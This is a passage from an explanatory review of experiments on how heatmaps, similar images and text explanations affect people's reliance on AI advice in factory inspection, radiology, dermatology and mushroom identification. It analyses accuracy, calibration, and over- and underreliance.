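The first experiment took place in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. The analysis covers 48 workers, who averaged 13.8 years of experience. Each judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, for a total of 9,600 judgments. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, for example because a component was missing or the wrong way round.

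Every worker saw a reference picture of a faultless board next to each photograph, along with the AI's quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but they didn't say how accurate it was. Twenty-six workers also saw an anomaly heatmap, which coloured the places where the board differed from faultless ones, while the other 22 did not.

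The second experiment ran online in early 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States, who had practised for 13.5 years on average. Each judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion (seven did), for a total of 5,650 judgments. All the radiologists saw a score on the same scale, and 52 also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap from the neural network that produced the score. They had no reference image, but one would have been little use because healthy chests vary far more than faultless boards do.

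The AI gave a score out of 100 rather than a verdict, so the researchers counted any score below 90 as advice that the item was bad. A score of 85 was therefore a warning, even though it sounds reassuring. Both groups had to interpret the same scale.

### Balanced accuracy and the AI alone

Because 86% of the items in each experiment were good, someone who passed everything without looking would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on good and bad items:

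$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good items passed}}{\text{all good items}} + \frac{\text{bad items caught}}{\text{all bad items}}\right)$$

The AI passed 169 of the 172 faultless boards and caught 26 of the 28 defective ones, so its balanced accuracy was ½ (169/172 + 26/28) = 95.6%. Passing everything scores only 50% on this measure, the same as guessing. On the X-rays, the AI was right about 40 of the 43 without lesions and 5 of the 7 with them, for a balanced accuracy of 82.2%.

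Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). In the table, the last column for the human groups is calculated from the other two.

| | Balanced accuracy | Bad items caught | Good items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, bare score | 88.6% | 82.0% | 95.2% |
| Workers, heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
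| AI alone, boards | 95.6% | 92.9% | 98.3% |
| Radiologists, bare score | 79.1% | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 77.2% |
| AI alone, X-rays | 82.2% | 71.4% | 93.0% |

Experienced workers did clearly worse than the AI when they saw only its scores. With heatmaps as well, they outperformed the AI by less than one point on average, and 19 of the 26 beat it. Few of the earlier experiments achieved this result, which is called complementarity.

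The radiologists with heatmaps also slightly outperformed the AI, but they made different mistakes. On average, they missed fewer than one of the seven lesions, while the AI missed two. They also reported lesions on about 10 of the 43 X-rays that had none, compared with three for the AI. Their plain accuracy was lower, at about 79% compared with the AI's 90%.

Whether the radiologists with heatmaps or the AI did better depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to raise a false alarm. Compared with the AI, the radiologists raised about five extra false alarms for each extra lesion they caught. Balanced accuracy weights a missed lesion the same as about six false alarms (43/7), so the radiologists score slightly higher on it. That weight comes from the mix of images in the experiment, not from medical judgment. Senoner and colleagues reasonably argue that missing a lesion is more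 serious than sending a healthy patient for a CT scan, but that doesn't establish how much more serious it is.

A single lesion also makes a large difference to the AI's own balanced accuracy. If the AI had caught one more of the seven lesions, its balanced accuracy would have been 89.4%, well above that of both groups of radiologists.

### How people treated right and wrong advice

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with lay people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. The rates for wrong advice are 100% minus the percentage of wrong advice that people overruled.

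| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, bare score | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Workers, heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Lay people, bare score | 92.9% | 34.2% | 58.7 points |
| Lay people, heatmap | 95.2% | 20.9% | 74.3 points |
| Radiologists, bare score | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

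The factory results match the pattern of heatmap A in the hundred cases. The heatmap improved calibration on these boards. Workers accepted more right advice and less wrong advice with it, and both differences were statistically significant. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened by 15.6 points among both workers and lay people.

With the heatmap, radiologists accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened by less than three percentage points, and d′, the sensitivity measure, rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9 when calculated from the group averages. On average, each radiologist overruled right advice in about 4.4 fewer cases and accepted wrong advice in about a third of a case more. Most of their gain therefore came from being persuaded to agree more often with an AI that was right on 45 of the 50 images.

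The paper's discussion does not reflect this difference. It attributes the improvement in general to experts following right advice and overruling wrong advice more often. But in the paper's results, the radiologists overruled wrong advice less often with heatmaps (50.8% against 57.7%). The paper reports no significance test for that drop, which may be due to chance.

Even in the factory, most of the benefit came from workers accepting correct advice. The heatmap helped each worker avoid about ten errors over the 200 boards, and in nearly all of these cases the worker would otherwise have overruled a correct score. The workers' main problem to begin with was relying too little on the AI's advice.

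Little of this would have been visible in trust ratings. According to the supplement to Senoner and colleagues' preprint, the workers' average agreement with "I can trust the Artificial Intelligence System" was 4.86 out of 7 with the score alone and 5.04 with the heatmap. The radiologists' averages were 3.87 and 4.07. Workers with heatmaps did rate the AI's performance higher relative to their expectations (6.08 against 5.00), although both groups had seen identical scores. Workers who saw only the score still gave the system 4.59 out of 7 for providing clear explanations, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on such questionnaires.

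### Explaining the model or pointing to the place

Senoner and colleagues call the heatmap an explanation that lets experts check the AI against their own knowledge. They write that it adds no information "from an AI perspective", because the score is the same. But it adds a lot for the worker, since a score of 60 suggests only that there is a fault somewhere on a board crowded with components, while the heatmap also suggests where. The heatmaps may have helped by showing people where to look, whether or not they explained anything about the model.

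The workers' mistakes fit this account. The 22 workers who had the score but no heatmap missed 18% of the defects, or about 111 misses in total. They accepted wrong advice only 15 times, so in at least 96 of these cases a worker approved a defective board that the AI had flagged. Presumably they inspected the board, found nothing and concluded that the AI was wrong. They made this mistake on about 17% of the defective boards that the AI had flagged, compared with about 7% for workers with heatmaps.

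Showing the location of a suspected defect also makes false alarms easier to dismiss. If the heatmap marks one capacitor, the worker can compare it with the same capacitor in the reference picture and see that nothing is wrong. This check is quick, much like following a highlighted path through a maze, and the worker doesn't need to understand why the AI gave the board a low score.

Benefiting from the heatmap does not require much expertise either. The lay people gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy from it, nearly as much as the workers, and caught 77.7% of the defects instead of 66.4%. A third group of lay people, with the reference picture but no AI, caught only 53.6%. The similar gains of lay people and workers suggest that the benefit did not come from comparing the AI's reasoning with professional knowledge, which the lay people lacked. The lay people still fell well short of the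 AI alone, with a balanced accuracy of 87.6% against 95.6%, so a company would have done better to leave the decision to the AI than to employ them as inspectors.

The X-ray results fit the account less well. The radiologists caught 90.4% of the lesions with or without a heatmap, even though pointing at a lesion should help people find it. Heatmaps improved their decisions only on X-rays without lesions. The radiologists may have taken the lack of a convincing hot spot as a sign that the lungs were clear, or the heatmap may have led them to give the score more weight in general.

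We can't tell from either experiment whether the heatmaps helped by showing the location of the fault or by explaining the score, because the bare score did neither. A third group could have seen the score and a plain circle around the suspicious spot. If circles helped as much as heatmaps, the benefit would come from the location. Designers who want to point at faults need a map that marks them precisely, and it matters little whether the map is faithful to the computation behind the score. They can also expect no benefit on tasks where everyone can already see where to look.

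An anomaly map marks where a board differs from faultless ones. Those places are both the AI's grounds for its assessment and the likely site of the fault, so the two are hard to separate even in principle. Grad-CAM, by contrast, can mark a region that influenced the network but contains no lesion. Senoner and colleagues say that other heatmap methods lead to similar results, but they compared only the maps, and only for the eight X-rays on which the AI reported a lesion. Grad-CAM's maps correlated at 0.92 with those from one alternative method and 0.63 with those from another. No radiologist made decisions with the alternatives, and agreement between methods doesn't show that any of them accurately marks what influenced the network.

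### Few errors, short time and excluded workers

The evidence on wrong advice comes from very few images. The AI was wrong on five of the 200 boards (three false alarms and two missed defects) and five of the 50 X-rays. In the factory, workers accepted wrong advice 15 times out of 110 with the bare score and 4 times out of 130 with the heatmap. The statistical tests account for differences between workers, but not for the possibility that another five errors would have been harder to spot. None of the four preregistered hypotheses was about overruling wrong advice. The closest was only about accepting correct advice, which the researchers called "trust".

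Faults were much more common in the experiment than in ordinary work. The researchers acknowledge this but expect it made little difference, since both groups saw the same images. That reasoning supports the comparison between the groups, but not the size of the effect or the comparison with the AI alone. According to the preprint's supplement, roughly one chest X-ray in 500 shows a lung nodule. If the experiment's detection and false-alarm rates held at that frequency, radiologists with heatmaps would raise about 400 more false alarms than the AI for each additional lesion they caught. Radiologists who expect few lesions would probably report fewer, so the real figure should be lower, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

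Workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 boards, about ten seconds each, which the researchers describe as realistic. Pointing to a fault helps most when time is short. With more time, workers could have compared each board with the reference picture piece by piece, and the group without heatmaps might have done as well. Among those who finished, the typical decision took about five seconds in both groups, so the heatmap did not slow people down.

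Six workers ran out of time, five of whom had the score without a heatmap. The researchers excluded all six, along with one worker who approved every board and one whose balanced accuracy was more than three standard deviations below their own group's average. The last rule is stricter for a group whose members perform alike, as the workers with heatmaps did, and the worker it removed was from that group. The published reanalyses imply that this person scored about 58%, hardly better than guessing.

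The exclusions did not create the result. With all 56 workers included, the gain was 8.1 points. With only the low scorer added back, the gain was 6.3 points, and the improvement in catching defects was no longer significant. For the radiologists, the gain ranged from 4.0 to 5.3 points depending on which rules were applied, and it fell just short of significance under one combination.

The researchers also had ties to industry. One of them, Torbjørn Netland, acknowledges funding from Siemens, whose factory hosted the experiment, and the published article lists EthonAI, a Zurich company, as a present address. The preprint states that the funders had no control over the research. Preregistration limited how much anyone could change the main analysis afterwards, and the code is public, but other researchers have to request the data. An independent replication in which the AI gave wrong advice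 more often would be more useful than further reanalysis of the data from these 48 workers.

### Picking mushrooms with an app

A series of Austrian experiments also found that explanations improved decisions among lay people doing a task with no reference picture. Benedikt Leichtmann and his colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz chose mushroom picking because many edible species have poisonous look-alikes, so a mistake in real life could be fatal. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's overview of the project, describes the experimental designs.

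Participants imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew with the help of Forestly, a fictitious phone app that showed the predictions of a real neural network. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species with percentages, indicated whether each was edible, and combined these into an overall edibility score. Half of the participants also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and photographs of similar mushrooms as explanations. All participants then judged whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it, and rated their trust in the app. The researchers chose a mixture of right and wrong predictions.

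*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment, which had 410 online participants. Those given explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and the researchers judged their trust to be more appropriate. Half of the participants also received a short lesson on how the AI worked, but it made no detectable difference. Neither did knowing more about mushrooms or AI, though the researchers had expected both kinds of knowledge to help.

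For the second experiment, the team built an artificial forest at the 2021 Ars Electronica Festival in Linz. Visitors walked through it with a tablet, scanned codes on ten model mushrooms and decided what to do with each one. The team obtained usable data from 328 visitors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations again led to more correct decisions, but this time had no significant effect on trust or on ratings of the app. Explanations improved decisions in both experiments but significantly affected trust in only one, so people can evidently benefit from explanations without reporting more trust.

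These two experiments cannot show how much of the benefit came from the heatmap, because everyone who saw it also saw the similar photographs. Festival visitors told the researchers that Grad-CAM was hard to understand and that they had mostly looked at the photographs.

The team therefore tested the explanations separately in a third experiment with 501 people. One group saw predictions alone, one also saw a Grad-CAM map, one saw similar photographs, and one saw a new kind of map that linked the highlighted areas to recognisable mushroom features. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reports that the similar photographs improved decisions most. Nguyen and colleagues had found the same for everyday objects.

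Before the third experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and worrying ones, such as a heatmap that highlighted the background instead of the mushroom. They expected reassuring explanations to help when the AI was right and worrying ones to help when it was wrong. According to the project overview, this held particularly for the similar photographs and the feature maps. For two mushrooms where the AI was wrong and the similar photographs looked suspicious, people who saw those photographs decided correctly much more often than the other groups. This is evidence of calibration, but only from two mushrooms. The benefit also depends on the explanation looking wrong when the advice is wrong, which designers cannot count on.

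Heatmaps show people where to look, which can explain much of the difference between the mushroom and circuit board tasks. A defect on a board is small and easy to overlook, but once workers look at the right component, they can usually judge it by comparing it with the reference picture. A mushroom in a photograph is easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether its cap and stem belong to an edible species. A red patch on the cap helps little with that decision, while a photograph of a similar mushroom gives people something to compare it with.

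## Clinicians given correct and incorrect AI readings

Senoner's radiologists each saw only five wrong readings, too few to show how a heatmap affects clinicians when the AI is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave doctors and medical students 80 readings each, 24 of them wrong, and compared heatmaps with written explanations. Participants accepted more wrong advice with a written explanation than with a heatmap. Seeing both made them more accurate, but only when correct advice came with good explanations and wrong advice with poor ones.

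### One AI system presented as four

All 85 participants had trained in reading chest X-rays, but none was a fully qualified radiologist. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to disagree with the AI but might still need its help. They doubled the payment of the most accurate fifth, which should have made checking the AI's advice more worthwhile, as larger bonuses did in the maze experiments.

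For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. They read 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The researchers told participants that the advice for each set came from a different AI model, so that their opinion of one model would not carry over to the next. In fact, the same network classified every image, and its advice was right 70% of the time in each condition.

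A language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the text. Such sentences describe where the evidence is, how large or severe it is, and how certain the radiologist is. The component generated an explanation for whichever finding the network had predicted, so wrong predictions also came with fluent supporting text.

Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated from 1 to 7 the correctness of each explanation, meaning how much of its information was clinically true. Correctness differs from faithfulness because a map can mark a genuine sign of disease that hardly influenced the network. For wrong suggestions, the radiologists rated how well the explanation pointed to findings relevant to the suggested diagnosis. A wrong suggestion could therefore have a highly rated explanation if the X-ray contained something that looked like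 the disease.

Kayser and colleagues named the four possible combinations:

| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

In one revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanations helped people reject the suggestion. In a misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, and its highly rated explanations led people to agree.

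### More agreement with text, right or wrong

Accuracy across all images did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The largest effect was in the misleading cases, where people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI with a written explanation than with none.

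Text also increased agreement when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a saliency map and 5.7 points more accurate than with the two combined. Across all cases, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other three conditions.

A rough calculation shows how this could leave overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose that text raised acceptance of wrong advice by 6.5 points compared with the other three conditions as a group. Write $\Delta R$ for the rise in acceptance of right advice. Since 70% of the advice was right and total agreement rose by 3.5 points,

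$$0.7\,\Delta R + 0.3 \times 6.5 = 3.5$$

which gives a $\Delta R$ of about 2.2 points. The change in accuracy is then 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 6.5, or about −0.4 points. A small gain on the many correct suggestions offsets a larger loss on the few wrong ones, and the gap between the two acceptance rates narrows by about four points. On these figures, text persuaded people and slightly worsened their calibration.

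### Why a heatmap made the text less misleading

Kayser and colleagues suggest that text leads to overreliance because it sounds assertive and human. Participants ranked the four models from best to worst, and the one with text had the best average rank (1.85), followed by the one with both explanations (2.05), the one with advice alone (2.98) and the one with a saliency map (3.11). They also estimated that the AI with saliency maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same network.

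A more specific reason is that people seem to have taken a written explanation as support for the advice even when much of the explanation was false. In general, people accepted advice more readily when its explanation was more correct, whether or not the advice was right, but this effect was weaker for text than for the saliency map or the combination of the two.

A misplaced patch of colour is probably easier to notice than a false sentence. A doctor can see at once that a patch lies outside the lungs, but has to search the X-ray to check whether there is a faint shadow at the base of the left lung. People who correctly rejected wrong advice rated the saliency map as more useful when it was less correct, apparently because they used bad maps as warnings. Their ratings of text did not follow this pattern.

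When both explanations appear, the reader can also compare the map with the text. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung and the map marks the right shoulder, at least one of them is wrong. Kayser and colleagues believe that participants combined the two in some way like this, but they did not test whether people noticed when the text and map disagreed. The least popular explanation might instead have made the whole display less convincing.

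That simpler account would explain why people accepted wrong advice less often, but not the results for insightful explanations. The researchers use this term for the revealing and convincing cases together, in which a poor explanation accompanied wrong advice or a good one accompanied right advice. For these cases, the paper reports an accuracy of 76.5% with text and how much more accurate the combination was than each of the other conditions, so the remaining figures can be calculated.

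| Shown with the advice | Accuracy in insightful cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing (bare advice) | 77.3% |
| Saliency map | 79.1% |
| Text | 76.5% |
| Saliency map and text | 83.6% |

The combination beat advice without an explanation by 6.3 points (p < .005), although the paper elsewhere reports a gain of 4.3 points. In the misleading and confusing cases, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (p = .06) and the saliency map alone by 4.9 (p < .05). The gains and losses largely cancelled out over the whole set of images.

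### When the quality of an explanation is useful evidence

Judging advice by the quality of its explanation can be sensible. Let $g$ be the share of right suggestions that come with a good explanation, and $h$ the share of wrong ones that do. A good explanation then changes the odds that the advice is right as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{g}{h}$$

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and gives good explanations for 80% of its right suggestions and 40% of its wrong ones. A good explanation then raises the chance that the advice is right to 82%, and a poor one lowers it to 44%. If good explanations were equally common for right and wrong advice, clinicians couldn't use the quality of an explanation to judge whether the advice is right.

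In this study, correct advice usually had much better explanations than incorrect advice. However, the researchers chose the 80 images partly to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, so poor explanations may have been more or less common than they would be in a hospital. To know whether heatmaps would help its staff, a clinic would have to find out how often its own system produces convincing maps for wrong diagnoses.

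The researchers also did not assign the quality of explanations at random, so an error with a highly rated explanation may have occurred on an image that would have fooled people anyway. The comparison with advice alone and the statistical adjustment for differences between images reduce this problem but don't remove it. Each type of explanation also had its own cutoff between low and high ratings, so an image could count as insightful for text but not for the saliency map. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of the combination in insightful cases remained significant.

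Reading an X-ray took 36.0 seconds on average with advice alone, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Reading with both took only 0.3 seconds longer than with text, which fits the idea that people can quickly spot a badly placed patch on the map.

### Text and heatmaps for skin conditions

In a later experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the same kinds of explanation with many more people. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the AI, which classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The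 table shows the change in accuracy with AI help, in percentage points.

| Shown with the advice | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so each change in accuracy was also a change in agreement with the AI. Compared with the prediction and confidence alone, the Grad-CAM map added 0.9 points of agreement when the AI was right and 0.7 when it was wrong. It barely improved calibration, much as Nguyen and colleagues found with dog breeds. Text added 4.8 points of agreement with right advice and 6.5 with wrong advice, so it made people slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

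The people who read text nevertheless had the largest overall gain, because five-sixths of the advice was right. If the AI is right with probability $p$, text changes accuracy, relative to the prediction and confidence alone, by about

$$4.8\,p - 6.5\,(1-p)$$

percentage points. This is positive whenever $p$ is above about 58%. The same text would therefore raise average accuracy for almost any AI worth using, while increasing the number of people who accept a wrong diagnosis. A false reassurance about a melanoma could cost someone their life, so the average is a poor guide to whether such an explanation is safe.

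As in the X-ray study, text explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the advice was correct but the dermatologists had rated the explanation low, people did about 12 points better with text than with Grad-CAM. In one case, the AI wrongly called an irregular but benign mole a melanoma, and the text matched the mole's shape and colour to the standard warning signs. That would have seemed a sound diagnosis to someone without medical training.

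Clinicians were less susceptible. Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin condition in photographs, giving up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and they gained most when they saw only the prediction and its confidence. Digital Health Insights reports that text did not significantly improve their accuracy beyond the prediction alone, but that their confidence better matched whether they were right. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training, though not completely.

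Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians can resist the AI's errors, but the task may exaggerate their resistance. People who are right about one time in nine have few correct answers that wrong advice could change, whereas the clinicians in Kayser's X-ray study had many more. Those clinicians also only had to agree or disagree with a finding that the AI had already named, and many were still students. Together, the two studies suggest that training gives some protection from persuasive text, but they don't show how much training is enough.

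Both the public and the physicians did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before making their own judgement. This supports Schoeffer and colleagues' objection that experiments may understate how much advice influences people if they collect an initial answer before showing the advice. Kayser's participants saw the AI's suggestion together with the X-ray, as clinicians often would at work.

### Annotations on correct advice

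People sometimes take another X-ray experiment as evidence that visual explanations help non-specialists most. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine a written finding and diagnosis for each of eight patients. Some X-rays had an annotation marking where the condition was visible. The researchers also labeled the advice as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. They left two cases out of the analysis because neither had an annotated version.

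With annotations, the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians rose by 5.66 points (p = .042), to about the radiologists' level. The radiologists improved by 3.41 points, which was not significant (p = .120). These results don't show that annotations help non-specialists more, because the two gains differ by only about two points and the researchers do not report a test of that difference. The radiologists were already highly accurate, so they had less room to improve. On the hardest case, the annotation seemed to help them considerably too.

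The headline figure also overstates the evidence for AI advice specifically. In the main statistical model, an annotation multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.85), but the term for combining an annotation with an AI label had an odds ratio of 0.57. If the researchers coded the conditions in the usual way, an annotation multiplied the odds by 2.30 when the advice was labeled as coming from a radiologist, and by about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was labeled as coming from an AI. This difference was not significant (p = .139), so it may be due to chance. Accuracy was still highest when advice had both an annotation and an AI label, partly because the AI label itself made people more accurate.

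All the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was correct, and every annotated case was what Kayser calls convincing. Someone who accepted every diagnosis would have scored 100%, so the experiment can show that annotations reduce underreliance but not that they improve calibration. Gaube and colleagues specify that non-specialists benefit from *correct* advice.

The annotations were also more like a colleague pointing at the image than like a saliency map. They marked where the condition could be seen, and the researchers could attribute the same material to a human or an AI. As with the circuit boards, the benefit could have come entirely from showing people where to look. Confidence barely changed in either group, although the researchers had expected the marked area to make people surer about accepting or rejecting a diagnosis.

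### A deliberately biased model

Explanations should be most useful when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake, because heatmaps might reveal that it relies on the wrong features. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with hospital clinicians. The experiment used short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with predictions from a standard AI model and a systematically biased one.

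The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician viewed nine cases, six with a prediction.

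Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4% compared with their accuracy without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and the explanations did not prevent the harm. Both changes were statistically significant. The 4.4% gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it doesn't measure the heatmap's contribution alone.

The damage from the biased model was more than twice as large as the benefit from the standard one. If a hospital's model were biased for one group of patients and worked normally for another group of the same size, it would therefore do more harm than good overall. If clinicians cannot recognise the bias from heatmaps, someone has to test for it on different groups of patients before anyone uses the model.

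The result does not contradict Kayser and colleagues, who found that people could use poor maps as warnings. Their participants still missed many errors, and plausible saliency maps made them less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A biased model can also produce plausible maps. For example, if it overestimates heart failure in one group of patients, its heatmap may still mark the heart, where a clinician would expect to look.

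### Radiographers who disagreed with the map

Correct advice can also come with an unconvincing heatmap. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 12 radiographers from across the United Kingdom qualified to write diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of the arm, shoulder or hand, marked any abnormality, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and only then learned whether the AI had judged the X-rays normal or abnormal.

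On the abnormal examinations, the radiographers disagreed with the heatmap in 45.8% of cases, meaning that it marked none of the areas they had identified, and fully agreed with it in only 22.2%. Both percentages fit a total of 144 judgements, which leaves 46 (about 32%) in partial agreement. The AI's diagnosis still matched the radiographers' majority opinion on 26 of the 30 examinations, so it was often right about whether an abnormality was present while its heatmap apparently marked the wrong place.

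This is the confusing combination in Kayser's scheme, and it seems to damage trust. The radiographers trusted the system more when they agreed with its output, and trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the heatmap (.515 and .584 by two methods) than with the diagnosis (.309 and .369). Adding a Grad-CAM map to an accurate system could therefore make experienced staff trust it less.

Lower trust might be justified. If the network recognises a fracture from something other than the bone, it may fail on X-rays from another hospital. But a Grad-CAM map is coarse and does not always show accurately what the network used, so the radiographers could not tell whether the network had used the wrong evidence or the map was inaccurate. Agreeing with the map does not necessarily justify more trust either, because the map will also match a radiographer's marking when the radiographer and the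 AI both mistake the same harmless line for a fracture.

The study measured trust far better than acceptance. Only two responses indicated that the AI's feedback as a whole would have changed a radiographer's initial decision, so even the heatmaps the radiographers liked would have had little effect on their decisions. The correlations come from repeated ratings by 12 people, and the radiographers' own majority opinion served as the correct answer. They also rated their trust immediately after saying whether the heatmap matched their view, which probably strengthened the correlation between the two.

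Clinicians may respond to the same explanations in opposite ways. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. When the researchers added explanations based on typical example images, some sonographers did worse than with the prediction alone, which an average over a small group can easily conceal.

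### Difficult brain scans and the cost of rejecting right advice

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) included wrong advice. The study was larger than the experiment with correct annotations and was led by the same psychologist. 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Each reviewed scans from 50 patients three times in separate sessions: without AI, with AI advice alone, and with advice plus annotations on the scan. This design compares people with themselves, which removes differences in skill between groups.

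Annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on the more difficult scans that showed bleeding. This is the best evidence so far that an overlay can help clinicians on difficult cases, because the study compared annotated advice with both unannotated advice and no AI. Small bleeds are easy to overlook, so the annotations may have helped in the same way as the anomaly maps of circuit boards.

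The study does not report a corresponding fall in overreliance. An annotation that led readers to accept every suggestion would also reduce underreliance, so the result is consistent with both heatmap A and heatmap C in the hundred cases.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that is almost certainly the published version of this study, because it has the same design and number of participants. Fifty participants were expert radiologists and 75 were less experienced. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Compared with reading the scan without AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of an accurate diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). That figure therefore includes the benefit of the advice itself, and it excludes cases in which the advice was wrong.

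Readers were not significantly faster with annotated advice than without AI (1.81 seconds faster, p = .071). But they rated annotated advice as more useful than bare advice, and less experienced readers did so especially. Kayser's participants, by contrast, preferred bare advice to a saliency map, perhaps because a coarse patch over a lung is harder to interpret than a mark on a suspected bleed.

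Gaube and colleagues argue that underreliance harmed the brain-scan readers more than overreliance did. The mix of right and wrong advice makes this likely. When an AI is right about 40 of 50 scans, people have four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. If, for example, they reject 10% of the right advice and accept 30% of the wrong advice, they make four errors of underreliance and three of overreliance, even though they are three times as likely to err when the advice is wrong.

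Other recent research also finds that clinicians often reject advice they should accept. *Calibrating Reliance*, a study of more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, found that AI advice improved average accuracy by only two percentage points. Participants failed to use good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and those failures did more damage. However, they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

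These results strengthen the case for using annotations in medicine, even if the annotations only persuade clinicians to follow an accurate AI that they too often ignore. The results add little to what we know about calibration. The Jabbour experiment shows the risk of relying on persuasion when a model may be biased.

AI help can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Novak (2026) tested readers of head CT scans with and without qER, a system that reports abnormalities and marks them on the scan. With qER, the readers detected more abnormalities but raised more false alarms. As with Senoner's chest X-rays, whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed abnormality is than a false alarm. Since Novak's readers never saw qER's output without the markings, the study cannot show how much the markings contributed to either change.

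## Baggage screening and sonar mine hunting

Clinicians who use an AI system every day see it make mistakes and may change how much they trust it. Few of the experiments so far could track such changes, because most measured trust only once, if at all. Two studies of people examining images for dangerous objects show what a single rating can miss. One followed baggage screeners before, during and after a run of AI errors. The other compared what sonar operators thought of heatmaps with how well they performed. Neither found that heatmaps led to better decisions than advice alone.

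### Thirty-nine bags and three errors

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 281 Americans played airport security officers. The researchers analyzed data from 280 of them, excluding one who had agreed with the AI every time it was wrong, which they took as a sign of inattention.

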